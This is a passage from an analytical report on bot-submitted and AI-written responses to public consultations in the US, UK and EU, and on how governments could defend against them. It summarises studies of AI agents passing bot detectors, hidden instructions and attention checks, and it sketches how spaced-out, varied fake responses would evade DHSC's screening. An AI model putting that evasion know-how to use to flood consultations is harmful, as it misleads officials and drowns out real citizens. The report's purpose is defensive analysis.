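The task may have been easier than the survey results imply. Weiss had thrown away the half of the bot's comments he found least convincing, and his workers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each one. Officials might take longer and could look at technical records. But GPT-2 was a very weak model by today's standards, and the hand-picking he did in 2019 would hardly be necessary now.

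When the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency what he had done and gave it a list of his comments, which it agreed to disregard. The experiment therefore had no effect on Idaho's application, although it took up some of officials' time.

### Campaigns with AI tools, 2025–26

More recent campaigns have made it harder to distinguish helping people to comment from commenting for them. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, voted seven to five to reject rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* report, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company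 that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it.

Agency staff found some of the emails odd. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several emails, supposedly from different people, came from the same CiviClick address. The agency contacted 172 of the named senders, but Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied. Two had sent their emails and three knew nothing about them. These replies are worrying, but they are weak evidence of how many emails were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random sample, which they weren't, the 95% confidence interval for the unauthorised share would run from about 15% to 95%.

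Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails either. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had not used its AI tools in this campaign. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency found the emails suspect after examining their language and metadata, but did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them. The *Los Angeles Times* headline therefore has the same problem as the British headlines about "AI bots". It is also uncertain whether the emails decided the vote, because a federal prosecutor had threatened to take the board to court if it penalised gas appliances.

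The San Francisco Bay Area had a similar dispute on a much smaller scale. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for a campaign that used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to send at least 85 letters to the local air regulator about rules to phase out gas water heaters. Ten of the supposed senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had sent nothing. The regulator's staff later recommended a one-year delay. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council campaigned against the rules. The council would not say what the money was for.

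A regulator that normally hears from almost nobody may find 85 letters persuasive, but that many automated responses would not have noticeably changed the percentages in the UK consultation.

CleanTechnica (2026) reported that in March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's Attorney General to investigate the Southern California comments, and that they had similar concerns about the Bay Area. Takemura also describes a case in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named on them had not written them. Officials in Ohio have been arguing about seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). Most of these cases involve using real people's names without their consent, which is a more serious accusation than using AI.

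#### Philip Morris and the EU tobacco rules

The case closest in subject to the UK's is the European Commission's 2026 consultation on its tobacco directives, which drew more than 80,000 responses. Philip Morris International offered an AI tool called "Your Voice, Your Choice" and promoted it with QR codes on posters in tobacco shops. Users answered a few questions, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit.

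Two Dutch news organisations, Pointer and NOS, ran more than 65,000 of the responses through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed about 22,500 of them (35%) as AI-written. Génération Sans Tabac, a French anti-smoking site, reports that nearly all of these came from Philip Morris's tool. Users of the tool could choose from eleven concerns, only one of which favoured stricter rules. At least 50 responses also contained objections to regulation that the tool had inserted without the user choosing them. Torbidoni reported Philip Morris's reply that users could edit the text and decide whether to send it. The company also accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens.

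The company has a point about who took part. A person had to submit each response, and many of those people presumably did oppose the new rules, although DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) calls the responses "fake". They were campaign responses, written with a template that steered people more strongly than usual. The tool offered ten arguments on one side and one on the other, and sometimes added arguments of its own, which is much harder to defend.

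In *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, a motion in the Dutch parliament, Synhaeve (2026) says British American Tobacco used a tool comparable to Philip Morris's. In August 2026 the Dutch advertising watchdog ruled against the Philip Morris campaign for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising, not for distorting a consultation. The watchdog recommended that the company stop advertising in this way, according to TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026), an article on an anti-smoking site. The ruling did not remove any responses from the Commission's consultation.

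People also use AI to write submissions on their own, without an organiser. An Irish office that hears appeals about access to environmental information has received long, error-filled submissions that applicants wrote with AI. The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of automated appeals (*Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email*, 2026). Each appeal costs €50, so the people who send them are probably sincere.

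### When real people look like bots

In autumn 2025 the European Commission consulted on a plan to make EU countries tax vaping liquid and nicotine pouches. It received 18,480 responses, mostly from consumers who opposed the tax. People argued about who had sent the responses nearly as fiercely as they argued about the tax.

*Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an article in the magazine The Critic that defends the respondents, sets out the accusations against them. A consultancy called Impact Unfiltered told the news outlet Politico that thousands of the responses used terms created exclusively by the tobacco industry, including "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". Rutger Bregman, the Dutch writer whose organisation gave rise to the consultancy, called the episode "democratic hijacking" and the respondents "corporate sock puppets", meaning false identities that a company controls. A member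 of the consultancy suggested that the Commission disregard the results. David Boublil, a Commission tax official, said only that some submissions were probably coordinated and did not necessarily represent individual views.

The vocabulary was poor evidence. Public health researchers have used "harm reduction" for decades, and a vaper could easily have picked it up from a leaflet or a news story. The count is also disputed. Impact Unfiltered said the phrases appeared in more than 6,000 responses, about a third of the total. Clearing the Air, a website that covers harm reduction, found each of them in fewer than 1,500, about 8%, and said that respondents more often wrote "less harmful" and "black market".

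Clearing the Air also found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of responses. This is weaker evidence against bots than it would have been in 2017, because a language model can now write thousands of comments without repeating itself, and a sender can spread them out, as Weiss did. Weiss needed only 1,001 comments for a majority, so The Critic's argument that a professional operation would have sent far more than 18,480 is unpersuasive. A better argument against bots is that respondents had to open an account with an email address and two-factor verification, so each false identity would have taken some effort to create.

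Researchers at the University of Bath, however, analysed 18,477 responses by computer and found "multiple large groups of near-identical submissions", according to their conference abstract, *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026). They took these as a sign of coordination or mass-distributed templates, especially in countries with active tobacco or nicotine lobbies. The abstract does not give the number or size of the groups, so it is hard to compare with Clearing the Air's claim that only 133 responses came through copy-and-paste forms. The two analyses may also have defined copies differently.

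Even if the Bath researchers are right about the templates, they have found campaign responses rather than bots, as in the Australian case that Davey reported. Health and environmental charities use the same method. According to The Critic, 99.9% of the 473,461 responses to a 2021 EU consultation on corporate governance came through forms that large campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth had set up. Anyone who rejects the vapers' responses because they were coordinated would have to reject nearly all of those too.

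Some 17,200 EU citizens responded to the tax consultation, making up about 93% of responses. Disregarding the results would have meant ignoring all of them because some used certain phrases or shared a link. There is no public evidence that most of them were anything but people who did not want to pay more for vapes.

The UK consultation shows how to exclude automated responses without discarding genuine ones that agree with them. DHSC judged responses by how they had arrived, so it kept the roughly 5,000 valid ones that took the same side as the bots. But the publicity about the bots makes it easier for campaigners and officials to dismiss the next large batch of objections from vapers. Dylan Plummer, a campaigner for the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments there are, "the less credible all comments in general will become". His own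 side accuses CiviClick of faking opposition, so he had nothing obvious to gain by saying this.

### Is the UK case a first?

The cases differ in how much of the work was automated and in whether anyone found out who was responsible. The EU row covers the tobacco directives, not the tax.

| Consultation | Responses in question | Method | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
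| Net neutrality, industry campaign (2017) | 8.5 million | Marketing firms invented supporters | Attorney General's investigation | Repeal went ahead; three firms paid $4.4 million |
| Net neutrality, student (2017) | About 7.7 million | One person sent them in bulk | Attorney General's investigation | Repeal went ahead |
| Medicaid in Idaho (2019) | 1,001 | AI wrote comments and a bot submitted them | Weiss told the agency | Agency agreed to disregard them |
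| UK vaping and smoking (2023) | 90,835 | Bots ticked boxes | DHSC's checks | DHSC excluded them; sender unknown |
| Southern California heaters (2025) | More than 20,000 | Campaign platform sent emails; use of AI disputed | Staff suspicions and press inquiries | Board rejected the rules; lawmakers sought an investigation |
| EU tobacco directives (2026) | About 22,500 | AI wrote responses and people submitted them | Journalists' analysis | Dutch watchdog ruled against the advertising |

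The FCC's net neutrality consultation suffered large-scale automated interference before the UK consultation did. The share of fake responses was similar, at about 80% for the FCC and 76% in the UK.

Weiss's experiment is a much closer precedent. It concerned health policy, his bot ran without help once started, and it supplied most of the comments in an official consultation. He published this years before Maani and Gilmore's study. There are still three ways to distinguish it from the UK case. Medicaid pays for people's medical care, whereas "public health" often means preventing disease across a population, for example by curbing smoking. A thousand comments may not count as large-scale. And Weiss withdrew his comments before they could affect anything, while whoever sent the UK responses left DHSC to find them.

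Only the last of these is a strong reason to set the experiment aside. Few readers of a press release would consider Medicaid separate from public health, and 55% of the comments is a large share. The University of Bath's unqualified claim of "first documented evidence" is too strong, because Weiss had already documented that a bot could do this in a health consultation. Maani and Gilmore's more cautious wording is reasonable if "instance" means a real attempt to influence policy rather than a test.

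The Philip Morris campaign took place more than two years after the UK consultation closed, and people submitted the responses themselves, so it does not contradict the claim.

An earlier case could still turn up, because other governments may not have looked hard for one. If a health agency received thousands of fake comments before 2023 but never checked for them, researchers would have had nothing to cite. Weiss noted that nobody could say how large a part bots were playing in American federal consultations in general. If the UK case is the first on record, officials documented it before academics did.

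The UK responses are unusual among these cases because the bots wrote no text and the sender remains anonymous. The senders in 2017 varied their comments by swapping synonyms, and Weiss's program invented life stories. Investigators traced most of the fake net neutrality comments to their sources, Weiss came forward, and reporters found the companies behind the Californian and European campaigns within about a year.

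## What would protect future consultations?

Stronger screening would probably stop another attack as crude as the one in 2023, but recent experiments suggest it could miss responses that an AI system writes and submits. Identity checks would stop more fake ones but also put off some real people. Ministers could make fake responses less useful by relying less on how many people gave each answer, and a survey of randomly chosen people would help them do that.

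### What the researchers, Demos and DHSC have proposed

Bot Mutiny reported that Maani and Gilmore recommended stronger bot screening and explicit conflict-of-interest questions and barriers. They noted that CAPTCHAs and limits on responses from one IP address might make automated campaigns harder, but that the incentive to influence consultations would remain. In a *Mirror* passage that Black quotes, they added that screening tools need "constant evolution" and that bodies with fewer resources than DHSC may be at greater risk.

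They may have had in mind bodies such as a council that uses a free online form builder. *Perceptions and Interest in Healthy Longevity Medicine Among Adults in Nigeria* used Google Forms for its survey, which gave the researchers no IP addresses or response times. The paper described these as the strongest indicators of automated responding. Without them, the researchers could not have detected a bot that filled in the whole questionnaire, or a person who answered twice from different email addresses.

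Azzurra Moores of Demos warned that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. Some barriers do this far more than others. Few people would notice a limit on IP addresses, but a passport check would stop some from responding at all.

DHSC's spokesperson promised that the department would remain alert to interference but announced no new measures. As of early December 2026, the government is not known to have changed its Consultation Principles or its online forms because of the study. It is, however, changing how officials analyse responses. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, all central departments should be able to use an AI tool called Consult from 2027, subject to further testing.

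### Asking about conflicts of interest

In 2023, DHSC asked respondents about links to the tobacco industry. An obvious addition is to ask about links to the vaping industry too, which would take honest respondents a few seconds to answer.

However, a program can easily tick "no". Even honest answers may not reveal an industry campaign if ordinary vapers submit text that the industry wrote, as in the Australian case that Davey reported. A department could also ask whether somebody else supplied the wording, which would identify charities' campaigns as well as companies'. If officials later found that a respondent had lied, they would at least have a clear reason to set the response aside.

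### Rate limits and CAPTCHAs

A rate limit caps how many responses a server accepts from one IP address in a given period. It works best when the responses come from few addresses, as DHSC said the 2023 bot responses did. The federal website in Weiss's Medicaid experiment may have had a rate limit, since it eventually blocked his laptop.

The right limit is hard to choose. A limit of 20 responses a day per address could shut out staff at a large hospital, yet a sender with 100 addresses could still submit 112,000 responses in eight weeks. Officials could instead accept every response and examine the addresses that exceed the limit, which would avoid turning honest people away.

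Traditional CAPTCHAs ask visitors to read distorted letters or pick out pictures, which can be difficult for people with poor sight or dyslexia. Some newer ones score a visitor's behaviour in the background, which takes the visitor no effort but passes information about them to the company that runs the service. CAPTCHAs also don't stop the low-paid workers whom Canadian Government Executive describes, because those workers are people.

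### AI systems that complete surveys

Most of the evidence on AI respondents comes from academic surveys. Researchers test "agents", which are language models that control a web browser.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, gave 3,242 people in the United States and nine AI agents a survey about attitudes to AI. Each agent completed it 40 times. The researchers used 16 checks, including commercial bot detectors, hidden instructions that only a program would normally read, and a question about whether the respondent had used AI.

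Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. One commercial detector flagged none of the 360 runs. Another, Google's reCAPTCHA v3, always flagged two of the agents and never flagged three others. The most effective check was a hidden tick box, which caught one agent on every run but another on only 3% of runs.

Written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did. The agents that ran on freely available models wrote the least like people, although their timing was more human than the commercial agents' timing. These results compare group averages, so they do not show how reliably an official could judge a single comment. The researchers also did not try to train the agents to imitate people better, as a determined sender might.

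Each completed survey cost at most $1.81, and agents running on the researchers' own computer cost only a little electricity. AI agents still seem to be rare on most platforms that pay people to take surveys, which other researchers have attributed partly to the low pay. Low pay gives governments little protection, because somebody who wants to change a law does not need each response to earn money.

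At those prices, 1,000 responses would cost at most $1,810. Sending as many responses as in 2023 would be less practical on a single computer. The fastest agent that ran locally took about five minutes per survey, so it would have needed almost 11 months to produce 90,835 responses. A sender with AI might therefore prefer fewer, more convincing responses.

Many surveys also include attention checks, questions that test whether a respondent is reading properly. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three small, freely available models on a survey they had built. In 600 trials, the models passed the attention checks built into its pages every time. Such questions may still catch careless people, but they are poor evidence that a respondent is human.

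#### Would survey researchers' defences suit a consultation?

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends telling respondents whether they may use AI, asking whether they did, recording keystrokes and including attention checks that need a written answer. The instructions and the question would be easy to add, but only one of the nine agents that Rilla and colleagues tested regularly admitted to being AI.

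Keystroke tracking is poorly suited to consultations. A charity may spend weeks agreeing its answers in a shared document and then paste them into the form, and a disabled person may dictate theirs. Either could look suspicious. Many people would also object to a government department recording how they type.

*Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* describes an international survey of people with Long COVID. When bots arrived, the researchers closed the survey link, then restricted recruitment and added questions to check that respondents were genuine. They kept 17% of responses from the first round and 49% from the second, although they removed many because they were incomplete rather than fraudulent. A government can add questions too, but it cannot restrict recruitment without giving up the principle that anyone may respond.

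Bots in research surveys may also behave differently from those in consultations. In *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale. A sender with a political aim would favour one side, so a filter that looks for mid-scale answers would miss those responses.

### How DHSC's checks would fare against 1,000 careful responses

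Suppose a sender had submitted 1,000 responses against restrictions on disposable vapes in 2023, each with differently worded comments, spread evenly over eight weeks and many internet connections. One would have arrived about every 81 minutes, or about 18 a day, while DHSC was receiving an average of 500 valid responses a day.

| DHSC's sign | 90,835 responses in 2023 | 1,000 careful responses |
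|---|---|---|
| Data that did not fit the survey flow | Present | Absent if the program used the form as a person would |
| Duplicates | Often present | No repeated comments; ticked answers the same as many honest opponents' |
| High frequency | Often present | Absent, at about 18 a day |
| Few IP addresses | Often present | Absent |

DHSC would probably have counted nearly all of them. Support for restricting disposables would still have been about 76.8%, down from 79.6%. Fake responses would have mattered more on a closer question. Opponents of restricting vape flavours led by only four percentage points, so 1,000 fake responses in favour of restrictions would have brought the two sides roughly level.

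Software that detects AI-written text would not solve the problem, because honest people use chatbots too. If 10% of the valid respondents had used one to write their comments, even a perfect detector would have flagged about 2,800 of them alongside the 1,000 fakes. If officials had then discarded every flagged response, most of the views they lost would have come from real people.

Officials could instead email some respondents to ask whether they had taken part. A random sample of 200 would include only about seven of the fakes, and many honest people would not reply. It would be better to sample from responses that shared a suspicious theme. If 1,500 responses made the same point and 1,000 of those were fake, a sample of 50 would include about 33 fakes. A missing reply would not prove that a particular response was fake, but an unusually low reply rate for one theme would be a good reason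 to investigate it.

### Confirming an email address or an identity

With email confirmation, a response counts only after the respondent clicks an emailed link. This stops a sender from using made-up addresses, and it alerts people whose addresses somebody else has used. The UK Parliament's petitions website works this way. The European Commission goes further by asking for an account with two-factor verification.

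Requiring people to confirm their email address would exclude some genuine responses, because some people would mistype the address or miss the confirmation message. People without email would need another way to reply. A determined sender could open many email accounts, but that takes more work than inventing names. DHSC collected email addresses in 2023 but has not said whether it asked anyone to confirm them.

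Identity verification is much stronger. Respondents could prove who they were with a document such as a passport or driving licence through GOV.UK One Login, the government's account for public services. Sending 1,000 fake responses would then require 1,000 stolen or borrowed identities. Rilla and colleagues also suggest stronger identity checks, though for survey platforms rather than governments.

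Requiring respondents to verify their identity through a login service would exclude people who lack the right documents or do not want to show them to the government. A shop worker, for example, might want to report anonymously that their employer sells vapes to children. The service could confirm to the department only that a respondent was real and had not already replied, but the shop worker would have to trust it to keep their name private.

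A compromise would be to make verification optional and publish the results for verified and unverified respondents separately. If DHSC had done this in 2023 and missed the bots, the two groups would have disagreed sharply about disposable vapes. Officials would then have known where to look for fraud, although the difference alone would not have proved it, since people who value their anonymity may hold different views.

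Identity checks do not stop real people from submitting words supplied by a company. Génération Sans Tabac reports that AI wrote 68% of the French responses to the EU's 2026 tobacco consultation. The people who used Philip Morris's tool to write theirs could have passed an identity check. A government can reasonably say where the wording came from, but it would need a much better reason than that to ignore the people who submitted it.

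### Publishing the evidence

A department could publish how many responses it flagged on each question, which side they took, when they arrived and how many IP addresses they came from. These totals would not identify anyone if the department left out very small groups. Publishing them would not stop bots, but outsiders could spot mistakes and other public bodies would know what to look for.

Publishing the responses themselves would let outsiders check more. Dutch journalists were able to check the EU tobacco consultation for AI-written text because they had the comments. But publication would also put privacy at risk, since a comment about somebody's illness or workplace can identify them even without a name.

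Detection methods are harder to publish safely. If senders know that officials investigate any address with more than 20 responses a day, they can stop at 20. A department could keep such thresholds secret and let an independent auditor examine the full records. The auditor would have to finish before the department deleted respondents' personal information.

### What fake comments could do to the Consult tool

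The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), developed Consult to sort written comments into themes. According to *Consult*, DSIT's public record of the tool, a language model first classifies each comment as supporting or opposing the proposal. It then lists the topics in batches of comments, merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. Finally, it labels each comment with the topics that apply. Officials can edit the topics and labels, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

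#### Trial results

The tool's first live trial was on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which received about 2,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials left the tool's labels unchanged for 60% of responses. Its average F1 score, a measure of how closely its labels matched the officials', was 0.76 out of 1. A comment scores 0.8 if an official chooses three themes for it and the tool picks two of those and no others.

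The officials saw Consult's labels before making their own decisions, so they may have agreed with it more readily than if they had started from scratch. Human reviewers don't agree perfectly either, and two of them scored 0.81 against each other in an earlier evaluation. Consult's clearest weakness was in detecting points missing from its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with nearly 800 times by officials.

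Consult did better on a 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales. Its F1 scores against two groups of experts were 0.79 and 0.82, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other, according to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The press release also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to match a group. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and they are still good.

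#### Speed and savings

The government says that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours, for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results. The experts can't have read every response, because 22 hours allows less than two seconds for each. At the Scottish trial's median of 23 seconds, checking 50,000 would have taken about 320 hours.

This matters legally because ministers have to consider responses conscientiously. DSIT's list of the tool's risks includes concerns about the need for all responses to be "appropriately read and considered". In May 2025 the UK government said officials would always review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them, which is a weaker promise than reading every response.

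The government hopes to save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. That appears to be the whole estimated cost of manual analysis, so the real saving would be smaller because officials would spend time checking the tool's work. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of existing methods at up to £100,000 per consultation.

Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments. The Department for Transport has its own AI tool for the same job. The department runs about 55 consultations a year and can receive more than 100,000 free-text responses to a single one (Horton, 2026, *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*).

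#### Accurate sorting does not detect fakes

The trials tested whether Consult interpreted comments correctly, not whether real people had written them. If Consult assigns a fake comment to the right theme, the comment still adds to that theme's count, and an official who checks the label will find no error.

The Scottish results show how easily fake comments could change the ranking of themes in a small consultation. On one question, officials counted the most common theme in 329 responses and the third most common in 142. A thousand fake comments making one new point would have put it first, with about three times as many responses as the next theme. Divided equally among three new points, they would have filled the top three places. Makinson and colleagues call these rankings "the key driver of policy recommendations".

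DSIT's record of the tool, published in May 2025, lists biased models and specialist vocabulary among the risks but does not mention fake or mass-produced responses. Such responses could also fool officials who count themes by hand, although someone who reads every comment might notice that hundreds sound alike.

Consult could also help officials find fake responses. Because it labels every comment by theme, they could compare the themes with arrival times, IP addresses and confirmed emails. A theme that came almost entirely from unconfirmed email addresses would deserve a closer look.

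### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

Officials can reduce the reward for sending copies by reporting what people argued and giving less prominence to how many said it. The Independent Water Commission (2025) partly did this. It received 50,114 responses, about 96% of them through four campaigns and 1,605 through the official online form. It named the campaigns and gave the number of responses from each. Where a campaign had asked the same question as the official form, the commission included the answers in its main results and noted the effect on the numbers. It reported other campaign answers separately. Its policy experts individually read long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

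AI could help with this kind of reading too. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that governments could use AI to pick out submissions that are novel, detailed or otherwise relevant. A thousand versions of one argument would then add little to the first. But a sender could still submit a persuasive story from an invented trading standards officer, so officials would need to check any factual claim that might change the policy.

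Ordinary people could lose influence to professionals. Someone who writes only that vapes helped them stop smoking says nothing new, but it matters to a minister if thousands of people have had the same experience. Officials would also gain more discretion over whose views count.

That discretion could look like an excuse to ignore unwelcome answers. The Critic accuses anti-nicotine groups of attacking the EU's vape tax consultation because they had "lost the numbers game". A department that stopped counting only after seeing the results would invite the same accusation. Before a consultation opens, the department should therefore explain how it will use the numbers.

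### Asking a random sample as well

A survey company can choose addresses at random and send each household an invitation with its own code. Bots can't respond without a code, although someone who is invited could still ask a chatbot to answer. If 80% of the public supported a measure, a simple random sample of 1,000 people would normally give a result within about 2.5 percentage points of that, provided the people who replied were similar to those who did not.

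Governments already use polls alongside consultations. In its report on the 2023 consultation, the UK government cited a YouGov poll for ASH in which 75% of adults in Great Britain supported banning sweet names, cartoons and bright colours on vape packaging. YouGov samples people who have signed up to its online panel, which is cheaper than inviting random addresses but gives AI agents more opportunity to join. A poll on disposables would still have been a useful check, because broad support in the poll and 81% opposition in the consultation would have given officials a strong reason to ask why the results differed.

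A survey costs money and only captures quick opinions, often from people who have never thought about the subject. A citizens' panel gives a smaller group, chosen by lottery, time to hear evidence and question experts. Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which brought together just over 100 people for six weekends in 2020. Bots are not a problem when the organisers meet everyone who takes part, but a panel is slow, expensive and too small to measure national opinion precisely.

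Neither method can replace the open consultation, because a random sample of the public may not include any vape importers or trading standards officers. But if ministers used a survey to measure public support, they would not need to quote percentages from the consultation, and anyone sending automated responses would gain much less by distorting those percentages.
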